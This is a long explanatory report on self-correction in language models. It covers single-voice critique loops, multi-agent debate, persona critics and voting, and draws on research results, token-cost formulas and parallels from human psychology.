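# Multi-agent debate and persona-based critics as self-correction in language models

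## Self-criticism with one voice and with several

A large language model's first answer to a question is often wrong. Self-correction methods use the model's own output to make a second attempt. In the simplest version, the model writes an answer, criticises it and writes a new one, all in a single voice. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Other methods assign identities to the critics, such as a safety engineer or a tenant whom a housing policy would affect, or collect separate verdicts from a panel of critics and combine them by a rule. Researchers have applied these methods to mathematics, factual questions, and judgments about safety and morals.

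In this report, an agent is one instance of a language model with its own prompt (the instructions and other text given to the model) and its own conversation history, so two agents can run on the same model. A critic is a model or prompt tasked with finding faults in an answer. A persona is an identity, profession or character that a prompt assigns to a model. Majority vote selects the most common answer among independent samples. Researchers also call this self-consistency when all the samples come from one model.

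### Answer, critique, revision

In the basic loop, the model first answers a question. A second prompt instructs it to review that answer and report any problems. A third prompt repeats the original question and includes the review. The last two steps can be repeated any number of times.

In an invented example, a model is asked the final price of an €80 jacket after a shop raises the price by 25 per cent and later cuts the new price by 25 per cent. The model answers that the two changes cancel out and the price is €80 again. A useful critique would point out that the rise applies to €80 but the cut applies to the new price of €100, which leaves €75. The model can then use the critique to correct its answer.

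The critique can also fail. The critic is the same model that wrote that the changes cancel out, and it may well approve the reasoning because plus 25 and minus 25 make zero. One reason is that the faulty sentence is still in the conversation, and whatever the model writes next depends on the preceding text. Another is that training may have left the model with a tendency to treat equal percentages as cancelling, which would show up on a second reading even in a fresh conversation. If the first answer had instead been €75, which is correct, a request to look for problems might have led the model to invent one and replace the right answer with a wrong one.

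A designer can easily deal with context by giving the answer to a new agent with an empty history. The model's habits are harder to deal with because every copy shares them. Whether extra voices help depends a good deal on whether context or habit causes more of the errors.

### Correction without an answer key

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced several of these gains to the experimenters' use of the correct answers to stop revision once the model's answer was right. This rule makes any method look better because it prevents changes from right to wrong. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains with the rule in place. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on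 CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

They then removed the answer key, so each model had to choose on its own whether to keep its answer. They call this intrinsic self-correction. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
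| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No model ended above its starting score on either test, but the size of the drop varied widely. All models except GPT-3.5 answered random samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4-Turbo's final 1.5-point drop on GSM8K amounts to three questions. The drops for Llama-2, and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, are much too large to be due to chance.

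Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer after review on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change its answer, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. They argue that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, so asking for a review mainly pushed them to change something. This effect was stronger on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options tend to look relevant to the question. The prompt's wording also affected the results. Llama-2's score on GSM8K fell from 62.0 per cent to 43.5 per cent after one review with a prompt asking it to report serious problems, and to 58.0 per cent with one asking it to verify the answer and explain.

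Huang and colleagues also show that self-correction can seem to help when the critique prompt merely gives fuller instructions than the original question. In one task, the model had to write text that included a list of given concepts. An earlier study had found that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues ran the task again with the same prompts, and the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1. The critique prompt described the requirements more fully than the original question did. When they moved the fuller description into the question, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. The same check applies to every critic with an elaborate prompt, including personas.

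The finding comes from 2023 models reasoning without outside feedback. It does not show what happens when the critic can run a program, consult a source or get feedback from a different model. It also does not explain why the models failed, because a model that approves its own mistake may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may have the knowledge and fail to use it.

### The self-correction blind spot

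*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tries to separate those two explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one condition, the error is in the user's message, and the model replies to it. In the other, it is at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. With the jacket problem, the sentence claiming that the changes cancel out would appear word for word in both conditions. If the model corrects the sentence in the user's message but not in its own reply, its failure to correct itself cannot be due to ignorance.

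Tsui turns the comparison into a single number:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text)

The blind spot is 75 per cent for a model that reaches the right answer 80 times in 100 when the error comes from the user, but 20 times in 100 when the error appears in the model's own text. It is zero if the model does equally well in both conditions.

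The test set contains 286 trivial questions with an obviously wrong answer, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error planted in a multi-step solution, and 448 harder problems with faulty solutions taken from real model output. Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. It was large on trivial questions too, which supports the view that lack of knowledge was not the limiting factor. Results varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had a blind spot of 97 per cent on the school mathematics problems, while a Qwen model of similar size, from Alibaba, had one of only 18 per cent on the trivial questions. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models on which the experiment could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

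Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, without any training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples from which models learn to converse. In ordinary collections, the median answer contains no words that signal a correction, because people write and prefer polished answers. In two collections generated by reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76 per cent, although hardly any of the examples were mathematical.

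Tsui also examined the internal activations of two small models and found that they differ consistently between the two conditions. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for user text made the models correct more of their "own" errors, while a shift of the same size in a random direction generally had no effect. At the strongest setting, the Llama model occasionally opened a new turn before correcting, as though its earlier text were someone else's message. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations towards the user-text pattern, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

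The 64.5 per cent figure describes models that answer straight away. Reasoning models have a small blind spot, and in some cases a negative one, which limits how widely the figure applies. The task limits it further, because Tsui's models had to stop and correct themselves without being asked, whereas Huang and colleagues explicitly asked their models for a review.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They disturbed the written reasoning of several open-weight models and observed robust recovery, with the models sometimes admitting the error openly and sometimes repairing it silently. Models without training in long reasoning also recovered. One plausible reason for the contrast with Tsui's results is when the error appears. Silver and colleagues interfere with reasoning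 that is still under way, while in Tsui's simplest test set the model appears to have already stated its final answer, and little in ordinary training encourages it to continue after that. Tsui and Silver's group agree that models that do not correct themselves often have the ability to do so.

Tsui observes that when one agent's output becomes another agent's input, the second agent receives any errors as part of someone else's text, where models are better at catching them than in their own. Adding a second agent might therefore help even if it is a copy of the same model. Tsui suggests this as an implication but does not test it with actual groups of agents.

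Planted errors are not necessarily ones that the model would make itself. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made unprompted and left uncorrected. When these were presented as coming from outside, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them, which Tsui treats as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a copy of a model as its critic, since the same model, reading as an outsider, still missed around nine in ten of its natural mistakes. Attributing an error to another speaker removes the effect of context but doesn't change the model's tendency to make the same mistake again.

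### Criticism from written principles

Telling a lone critic what to look for can give it something that the first answer lacked. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the company Anthropic, uses this kind of critique to produce training data for a less harmful assistant. The model first answers a provocative request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It is then instructed to criticise its answer in the light of a written principle, and then to revise it. In the wifi example, the revised answer advises against the plan as an invasion of the neighbour's privacy. The paper uses 16 such principles about harmlessness, many of them similar, and draws one at random for each revision, so an answer can be revised several times under different principles. The revised answers then serve as examples for further training. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written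 a revision. The paper also describes a simpler variant that skips the critique. The task differs from the one at which Huang and colleagues' models failed, because a principle names the kind of fault in advance, and noticing that an answer helps a burglar is probably easier than noticing a slip in a calculation. The procedure still has only one voice, since the same model applies the principles one at a time and no second critic argues for a competing principle.

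### The dialogical self

The idea that good self-criticism needs more than one voice is much older than language models. Some of the work on many-voiced models uses the word "dialogical", which comes from theories of the human mind. George Herbert Mead and Lev Vygotsky both traced the inner critic to other people. Mead, an American philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that people learn to see themselves by taking the attitude of others towards them. A child playing at shopkeeper and customer speaks for both, and in time acquires what Mead called the generalised other, an internal sense of how the community would respond. Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, held that children first use speech with other people, then talk aloud to themselves while solving problems, and finally talk to themselves silently, in inner speech.

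The Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin argued that Dostoevsky's characters are thinkers in their own right, each with a complete view of the world, and that the author does not reduce their voices to one. He compared such a novel to polyphonic music, in which independent melodies sound together. The Dutch psychologist Hubert Hermans applied this idea to the self. His dialogical self theory describes a person as a collection of I-positions, points of view from which the person can speak. Some are internal, such as "I as a teacher" or "I as a lover of jazz". Others are external and stand for people who matter to the person, such as "my father" or "my pupils". The "I" moves between these positions and can give each a voice, so that one may question or answer another. In *The Construction and Reconstruction of a Dialogical Self*, Hermans (2003) contrasts this with the view, which he traces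 to Descartes, that the mind is individual, disembodied and governed from a centre.

A person can have many positions without any dialogue among them. In the theory, a relation is monological when some positions silence or suppress others. In one case from this literature, a client named Mary sometimes felt like a witch who wanted to murder her husband, particularly when he was drunk. She told her life story once as Mary and once as the witch, and the two accounts differed in content, style and feeling. Mary and the witch had no exchange, since one or the other was always in control. After a year in which she kept a diary and learned to recognise and answer the witch's needs, the conflict had eased, and Mary reported that she could even use the witch's energy, for example when applying for a job. Hermans also devised a chart of positions, in which the client rates from 0 to 5 how prominent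 each internal position is in relation to each external one. Positions with similar ratings turn out to be near duplicates. A designer of critics would want a similar chart, because two critics with different names may amount to one position.

The theory describes how people experience themselves and was meant chiefly as a source of ideas for research and therapy. It does not predict that a person with livelier inner dialogues will get more answers right, so evidence on that question has to come from experiments.

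### Second opinions from the same head

Averaging the guesses of several people usually gives a better estimate than the typical single guess, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether averaging also helps when the guesses come from one person. Their participants answered eight factual questions and then, without warning, answered them again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess, and the gain was larger after three weeks. Vul and Pashler reasoned that the delay makes the second guess more independent of the first.

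In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) looked for a way to make a person's second guess more independent of the first without a delay between them. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events. One group then guessed again. The other group had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether it was more likely too high or too low, and use those thoughts to make a second estimate. Averaging the first estimate with a plain second guess improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points for the self-critical estimate and 7.1 points for the first estimate of a randomly chosen other student. Herzog and Hertwig described arguing against oneself as worth half the opinion of another judge. About a quarter of the students in the self-critical group lost accuracy.

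The instruction closely resembles a critique prompt for a language model. However, the students' self-critical estimates were not reliably better than their first ones, and the gain came from averaging the two. Averaging helps when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which happened in 7.9 per cent of cases with a plain second guess, 13.6 per cent with a self-critical one and 17.6 per cent with another person's. The revision loop discards the first answer and keeps the second, so it omits the averaging that helped the students.

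Researchers disagree about how much the self-critical instruction adds. Chris White and John Antonakis reanalysed the Basel data in 2013 with a measure of accuracy that does not depend on how often people simply repeat their first guess, and the advantage over plain guessing disappeared. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) conceded that the advantage depends on the measure but defended their own choice, arguing that people's reluctance to change their minds is a psychological fact that belongs in the analysis.

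Later experiments used something closer to a persona. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* reports five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults, some of whom made their second estimate as someone with whom they often disagree. Averaging the first estimate with this one was more accurate than averaging it with an ordinary second guess. Imagining a friend with whom one usually agrees worked about as well as simply guessing again, the researchers explain in Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*. A reanalysis by other researchers then found no increase in accuracy. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* concludes from three further preregistered experiments with 2,884 adults that taking a disagreeing perspective helps on hard questions and hurts on easier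 ones. The harm makes sense because when the first guess is close, a guess made to differ from it will tend to be further off.

In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed the largest dataset, about 1.2 million guesses by visitors to a casino chain at the number of objects in a large container. The closest guess each year won €100,000, and many visitors guessed more than once. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, but the average of ten guesses by one person was still slightly less accurate than the average of two guesses by different people.

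Their statistical model shows why. The error of each guess is the sum μ + u + v, where μ is a bias shared by the whole population, u is the person's own bias, and v is noise that changes from one guess to the next. The variance of u between people is τ², and the variance of v is σ². Averaging unlimited guesses from one person removes the noise and leaves an expected squared error of μ² + τ². Averaging one guess each from T people gives an expected squared error of μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when T = 1 + σ²/τ². In the casino data, τ² was about twice σ², so with the effects of learning removed, averaging unlimited guesses from one person is about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.5 people.

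The accuracy gain from averaging a visitor's first two guesses also grew with delay, from 16–18 per cent when both were submitted together to about 30 per cent when they were more than five weeks apart. Visitors chose their own timing, which weakens the inference that delay caused the larger gain, and van Dolder and van den Assem mention that a preregistered replication of the earlier laboratory work did not find a benefit from delay. Averaging also cannot remove errors that lean the same way. Visitors' errors did so in 2015, and the crowd's combined estimate was 86 per cent too high, even though it was calculated as a geometric mean to limit the effect of extreme guesses.

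### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Two agents that run on the same model with the same prompt share both μ and u. Sampling another answer only redraws v, so the group is equivalent to one visitor with many tickets. If Mead and Vygotsky are right, a person's inner voices may be more independent, because they derive from other people who knew and wanted different things. But my inner version of my father is limited to what I remember or imagine of him, and the Basel students' self-criticism gave them only a little over half the benefit of a real second person. Copies of a model are less independent than inner voices because they share all their training.

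A suitable persona prompt might still draw out knowledge that the plain prompt left unused, because the model was trained on text from an enormous number of people and can imitate many of them. Imagining a disagreeing friend seems to do the same for people faced with a hard question. Whether a persona changes the substance of an answer or only its tone is an empirical question. Using a different model is another way to get a different u, although separately built models may still share errors.

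Averaging is also hard to apply to multiple-choice answers. With dates and quantities, an overestimate can offset an underestimate, but multiple-choice answers have no middle. The nearest equivalent is majority vote, which corrects occasional errors but keeps consistent ones. If the jacket's correct price is €75 and the model gives that answer in six samples out of ten, the vote is right. If the model instead says €80 in six out of ten, the vote is wrong, and taking more samples only makes that outcome more likely.

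### Three designs with more than one voice

Researchers have used three main designs with more than one critic. One is multi-agent debate, in which agents exchange answers over several rounds and revise them. A vote or a judge model that reads the arguments then decides the final answer. Debate may help an agent with a wrong answer by showing it reasoning it had not produced itself, presented as someone else's text. But the exchange also exposes agents with right answers to wrong ones.

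Persona-based methods give each critic a different role to try to make their criticisms differ. The prompt may assign a profession or a temperament, so that one critic checks the calculations while another looks for unstated assumptions, or it may ask the critic to speak for a group that a decision would affect. The critics can all run on one model, which keeps costs low but makes the method depend heavily on how much a prompt can change the model's responses.

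In an ensemble of critics, each critic judges the same answer without seeing what the others wrote, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts into a decision. The rule might follow the majority, or it might send the answer back for revision if even one critic objects. Because the critics don't communicate, they can't persuade each other to drop a correct objection, but they also can't explain to each other why an objection matters.

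## How a debate among copies of one model runs

Most later work on multi-agent debate starts from a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, first circulated in 2023. The procedure requires only prompting a model and reading its replies, so it also works with commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

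### The protocol

Several agents, usually three, run on the same model and first answer the same question in separate conversations. Their answers can differ because the model generates its words partly at random, and a different word early in a calculation can change the rest of it.

A program then copies each agent's full answer, including the working, into the conversations of all the others and requests a new answer. In the code that Du and colleagues published, the wording of this request depends on the task. For school mathematics, the agent is told to use the other solutions as additional information and is given the problem again. For arithmetic, it is asked for an updated answer and advised to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice". Neither prompt includes an instruction to list faults. The single-voice loop has separate steps for critique and revision, but here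 the agent does both in one reply, if it criticises anything at all. When the program runs with only one agent, that agent is told to check its own answer, which is ordinary self-correction.

All agents revise at the same time. Each reads the others' answers from the previous cycle, so the third agent doesn't see the first agent's revision until the next one. A round here means one such cycle. Du and colleagues count the initial independent answers as the first round, so a debate of "two rounds" in their results contains a single exchange.

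The experimenter sets the number of rounds in advance, and the debate runs to the end even if the agents already agree. Du and colleagues found that the agents almost always converged on one answer. They described the agents as relatively "agreeable" and suspected that training on instructions and human feedback was the cause. Agents converged sooner when prompted to base their new answer on the others' opinions than when given those opinions as advice.

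If the final answers differ, the most frequent one becomes the result. In the published code, a tie is resolved by choosing the tied answer that comes first in the list, so if three agents give three different answers, the result is the first agent's answer.

### One calculation, three agents

In an invented example, three agents calculate 12 + 15 × 21 + 6 − 3 × 27. The correct working is 12 + 315 + 6 − 81 = 252.

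| | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 252 | 252 | 242 |
| Agent B | 242 | 242 | 242 |
| Agent C | 414 | 252 | 252 |
| Result of a vote | 252 (tie) | 252 | 242 |

Agent B has written that 15 × 21 is 305. Agent C has multiplied correctly but added 81 at the end instead of subtracting it. In round 1, C reads that both other agents subtract 81 and corrects its answer to 252. Agent B sees that the others have 315 but defends its 305 with a faulty check, saying that 15 × 20 is 300 and 5 more makes 305. In round 2, A accepts this check and replaces its right answer with a wrong one. C multiplies again and keeps 252 but loses the vote, although a vote after round 1 would have given the right result.

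In some of Du and colleagues' transcripts, debate corrects agents' wrong answers. In one problem, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly counted 595 gems, while the other guessed at the number of rubies and arrived at 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent adopted the right number of rubies but still misread the emeralds, which gave 560, and it needed another round to reach 595. In another transcript, two agents gave 269 and 369 for a calculation whose result is 275. After one exchange both answered 275, which a vote among their first answers could not have produced.

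### Results on six tasks

Three of the paper's tasks test reasoning: arithmetic of the kind above, school mathematics from GSM8K, and choosing the next move in a chess game between grandmasters, where the chess program Stockfish scores the choice. The other three test factual accuracy: writing short biographies of computer scientists, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, and naming valid chess moves. To limit expense, Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and a single exchange. The model was GPT-3.5. Their results on the reasoning tasks were as follows.

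| Task | One agent | One agent with reflection | Majority vote, no debate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Chess move score | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 105.2 ± 5.9 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |

Reflection, in which a single model critiques and revises its own answer, helped with arithmetic and chess but slightly lowered the GSM8K score, much as Huang and colleagues found. Debate also outscored both the single agent and reflection on the factual tasks, and Du and colleagues report further gains from adding agents and rounds.

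The margins of error are wide. The published code computes them as standard errors, and those on GSM8K are consistent with a sample of 100 problems, the number the code draws. If the runs are treated as independent samples, debate's lead over a single agent is only about one and a half standard errors on GSM8K (8 points) and nearly three on arithmetic (almost 15 points). Debate also had more attempts at each question, since three agents answering twice produce six answers. Voting without debate achieved a good part of the gain.

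The scores are now out of date. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), a single agent using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 87 per cent of the GSM8K problems tested, more than three debating copies of GPT-3.5 had solved.

### Opposed debaters and a judge

In Du and colleagues' procedure, three agents can all start with the same wrong answer and approve it. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, designed a debate to counter this problem. They argue that once a model is confident in an answer, it can no longer produce new ideas by reflecting on it, even if the answer is wrong. They call this degeneration of thought and suggest that it comes from biases learned in training, resistance to changing an answer, and a lack of outside feedback.

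In one example, a small circle rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. Asked how many times the small circle turns, GPT-3.5 divided the large circumference by the small one and answered 3. When it reflected, it wrongly confirmed its formula and repeated the answer. The correct answer is 4, because the trip around the large circle adds one turn.

One form of debate assigns opposing roles in advance. An affirmative debater answers the question, and a negative debater, whose prompt says that it disagrees, gives its own reasons and answer. They take turns, and each reads everything said so far. After each round, a judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution, and the debate ends if it has. If there is still no accepted solution after three rounds, the judge extracts a final answer from the whole record.

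Liang and colleagues tested this on questions where the obvious answer tends to be wrong. On 200 such arithmetic puzzles, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0 per cent alone, 27.5 per cent with reflection, 29.5 per cent with a majority vote and 37.0 per cent with debate. GPT-4 alone scored 51.0 per cent. They also tested translation of ambiguous Chinese sentences, including one in which "eating up" an enemy division means destroying it. For sentences with an ambiguous word, professional translators rated GPT-3.5's translations 3.14 out of 5 without help, 3.43 with reflection and 3.78 with debate, against 3.41 for GPT-4. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim that debate can lift GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which is true of the translations but not of the puzzles.

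The evidence for lock-in is weaker than the evidence that this debate helped. Liang and colleagues made both methods run for five rounds and found that self-reflection produced very little disagreement between rounds, while the debaters disagreed often. The competing translations in a debate also differed far more than the versions before and after reflection. But the negative debater was instructed to disagree, so much of that difference comes from the design. Models also don't always keep their first answers. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 abandoned many correct answers on CommonSenseQA when asked to review them.

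The choice of tasks also favours a debater that must reject the first answer, because the obvious answer is usually wrong. The judge sided with this negative debater more often, by 104 to 87 with GPT-3.5 in all three roles and by 124 to 67 with GPT-4, and Liang and colleagues believe this preference contributed to the gains. On ordinary questions, where the first answer is more often correct, the same preference could do harm.

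Prompting debaters to disagree on every point did not produce the best translations, and forcing the debate past the first round made them worse. The average rating also fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues read a sample of the longer debates and found that debaters forgot what others had said. Du and colleagues saw gains from extra agents using the same family of models, so the format and the task probably matter as well as the number of agents.

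A judge may also favour debaters that run on its own model. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it favoured the GPT-4 side by 136 to 52 when that side spoke second and by 120 to 77 when that side spoke first. Liang and colleagues interpret this as bias, but GPT-4 was also the better translator, so part of the preference may have been deserved.

### Seeking agreement or informing a judge

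Du and colleagues' agents are supposed to reach a common answer, and the procedure works only if at least some of them revise what they wrote. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for a different purpose, to help people supervise systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The debate succeeds if the judge learns enough to choose correctly, even if neither debater revises anything.

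Agreement-seeking debate among copies of one model is a form of self-correction, because the model reconsiders its own answers and produces new ones. Irving's proposal is a form of supervision. Liang and colleagues' design has features of both, but it is still self-correction when one model plays every role, since the result is a second attempt at the original question. If a different model is the judge, it becomes correction with outside help. That help may matter less than the quality of the debaters. GPT-3.5 debaters with the weaker Vicuna-13b as judge were rated 3.47, compared with 3.25 for Vicuna-13b debaters with GPT-3.5 as judge.

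Researchers also use debates to grade text that the debaters didn't write. Yu (2025) reviews several such systems in *When AIs Judge AIs*. In one, CourtEval, a grader scores a text, a critic attacks the score, a defender argues for the text, and the grader then revises the score. The grader corrects its own verdict, but the text doesn't change unless a further step sends the criticism back to the writer for a new draft.

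### What the agents have to read

Debate is expensive mainly because agents read one another's answers. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge by the token. Let N be the number of agents, k the number of peers whose answers each agent reads, and T the number of rounds after the first answers. Let Q be the length of the question in tokens and L the length of a typical answer in tokens.

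To give its first answer, an agent reads Q tokens. In round 1 its conversation contains the question, its own first answer and k answers from peers, which makes Q + (k + 1)L tokens. In Du and colleagues' code, the conversation keeps everything, so each later round adds another k + 1 answers to what the agent must reread. In round t it therefore reads Q + t(k + 1)L tokens. Adding up the first answer and all T rounds, and multiplying by the number of agents, gives:

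tokens read = N × [(T + 1)Q + (k + 1)L × T(T + 1)/2]

If every agent reads every other agent, k + 1 equals N, and the main term grows with the square of the number of agents and roughly with the square of the number of rounds. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives the same growth rate and reports a total of 59,500 tokens for a five-round, three-agent debate on GSM8K.

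A designer can reduce how much agents read by showing them only the latest answers. The factor T(T + 1)/2 then becomes T, so reading grows linearly with the number of rounds. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) gives a formula of this kind, which also grows with the square of the number of agents.

Suppose the question has 100 tokens and each answer 200. The agents then read the following numbers of tokens in total.

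| Agents and links | Rounds | Whole history | Latest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, each reads both others | 2 | 6,300 | 4,500 |
| 6, each reads all others | 2 | 23,400 | 16,200 |
| 6, each reads two neighbours | 2 | 12,600 | 9,000 |
| 6, each reads all others | 5 | 111,600 | 39,600 |
| 6, each reads two neighbours | 5 | 57,600 | 21,600 |

Six agents that answer once without debating read 600 tokens. In a debate, the agents also write N(T + 1)L tokens, or 7,200 for six agents and five rounds.

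Measurements roughly agree with this calculation. *GroupDebate* (2024) found that going from one agent to eight multiplied the number of tokens used by 36 to 49, depending on the task, and that going from one round to four multiplied it by 17 to 29. If the paper's first round is the independent answers and each agent rereads its whole history, the formula with the lengths above gives factors of 36 and 20, including the tokens that the agents write.

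### Fewer links and a central agent

The easiest change to the protocol is to let each agent read fewer peers' answers. Li, Du and colleagues (2024) test this in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, treating the agents as points in a network whose density is the number of links divided by the maximum possible. Six agents can have up to 15 links. If they form a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, there are six links and the density is 2/5. An answer then takes up to three rounds to reach the far side of the ring, so persuasive mistakes and good corrections both spread more slowly.

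On 100 algebra problems, debate among six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 64.0 per cent with all links and 66.0 per cent with the ring, which used 41.5 per cent fewer input tokens. On GSM8K both scored 84.5 per cent, and the ring used 43.6 per cent fewer input tokens. These reductions are close to what the formula predicts. The evidence that removing links raises accuracy is much weaker. As links were removed, the algebra score went from 64.0 to 67.5, 63.0 and then 66.0 per cent, which looks more like noise than an effect of density.

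Another variant sends all the answers through one agent. In the version Choi and colleagues tested, this central agent combines the others' answers and writes the updated response in each round. The total amount of reading grows more slowly with the number of agents, since only the central agent reads every answer. The table below gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for five agents running on one of two small open models.

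| Design | Qwen2.5-7B, 2 rounds | Qwen2.5-7B, 5 rounds | Llama-3.1-8B, 2 rounds | Llama-3.1-8B, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent reads all others | 73.8 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 67.6 |
| Sparse links | 73.3 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| Central agent | 65.5 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 56.7 |

A single agent averaged 72.1 per cent on the Qwen model and 62.0 per cent on the Llama model, so the design with a central agent did worse than no debate. With Qwen, the drop was mainly in calculation. After two rounds the central design scored 43 per cent on arithmetic, against 76 per cent when every agent read all the others, while on CommonSenseQA the two designs were level. One likely explanation is that an error by the central agent reaches the whole group at once, leaving no independent answers to outvote it. Sparse links barely reduced accuracy here, which fits Li and colleagues' results. Extra rounds generally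 lowered accuracy, whereas Du and colleagues saw gains with GPT-3.5.

Later designs select what each agent reads as the debate proceeds. In *S²-MAD* (2025), agents read only answers that differ from their own, because another copy of the same answer adds text to process but little information. As a result, an agent can't see how many others agree with it. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) selects links according to the agents' confidence, disagreements and past reliability. Such selection may be more elaborate than necessary. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compares it with giving each agent the answers of a few different peers chosen at random, and reports that this simple rule makes sparse debate more efficient.

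## How much comes from voting and how much from discussion

A debate that ends in a vote could beat a single answer because the vote can remove occasional mistakes or because discussion can lead agents to correct themselves. To separate the two effects, Choi and colleagues compared a vote on five agents' first answers with a vote after the agents had debated.

### Five agents on seven tests

The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. They debated for two, three or five rounds in three formats: each agent communicated with all the others, with only some of them, or through a central agent. The tests included 100 arithmetic problems, 300 GSM8K problems, 300 CommonSenseQA questions, and 272 medical and 126 formal logic questions from MMLU. For 300 HellaSwag questions, the agents had to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. For 300 pairs of replies from the human preference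 dataset HH-RLHF, they had to pick the reply people had preferred.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The debate columns show two rounds in which every agent read all the others.

| Test | Qwen, one agent | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, one agent | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
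| Medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonSenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Preference labels | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

On both models, the vote had a higher average than all nine combinations of debate format and length. It also took less compute, since five agents write five answers for a vote and fifteen for a two-round debate.

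With Qwen, voting beats debate overall only because of arithmetic. On the other six tests, debate averages 73.4 per cent and voting 73.2. With Llama, voting still leads without arithmetic, by 69.7 per cent to 67.2. Debate does better on formal logic and preference labels with both models, and on medicine and CommonSenseQA with Qwen, but only by one to eight questions per test, which could easily be chance.

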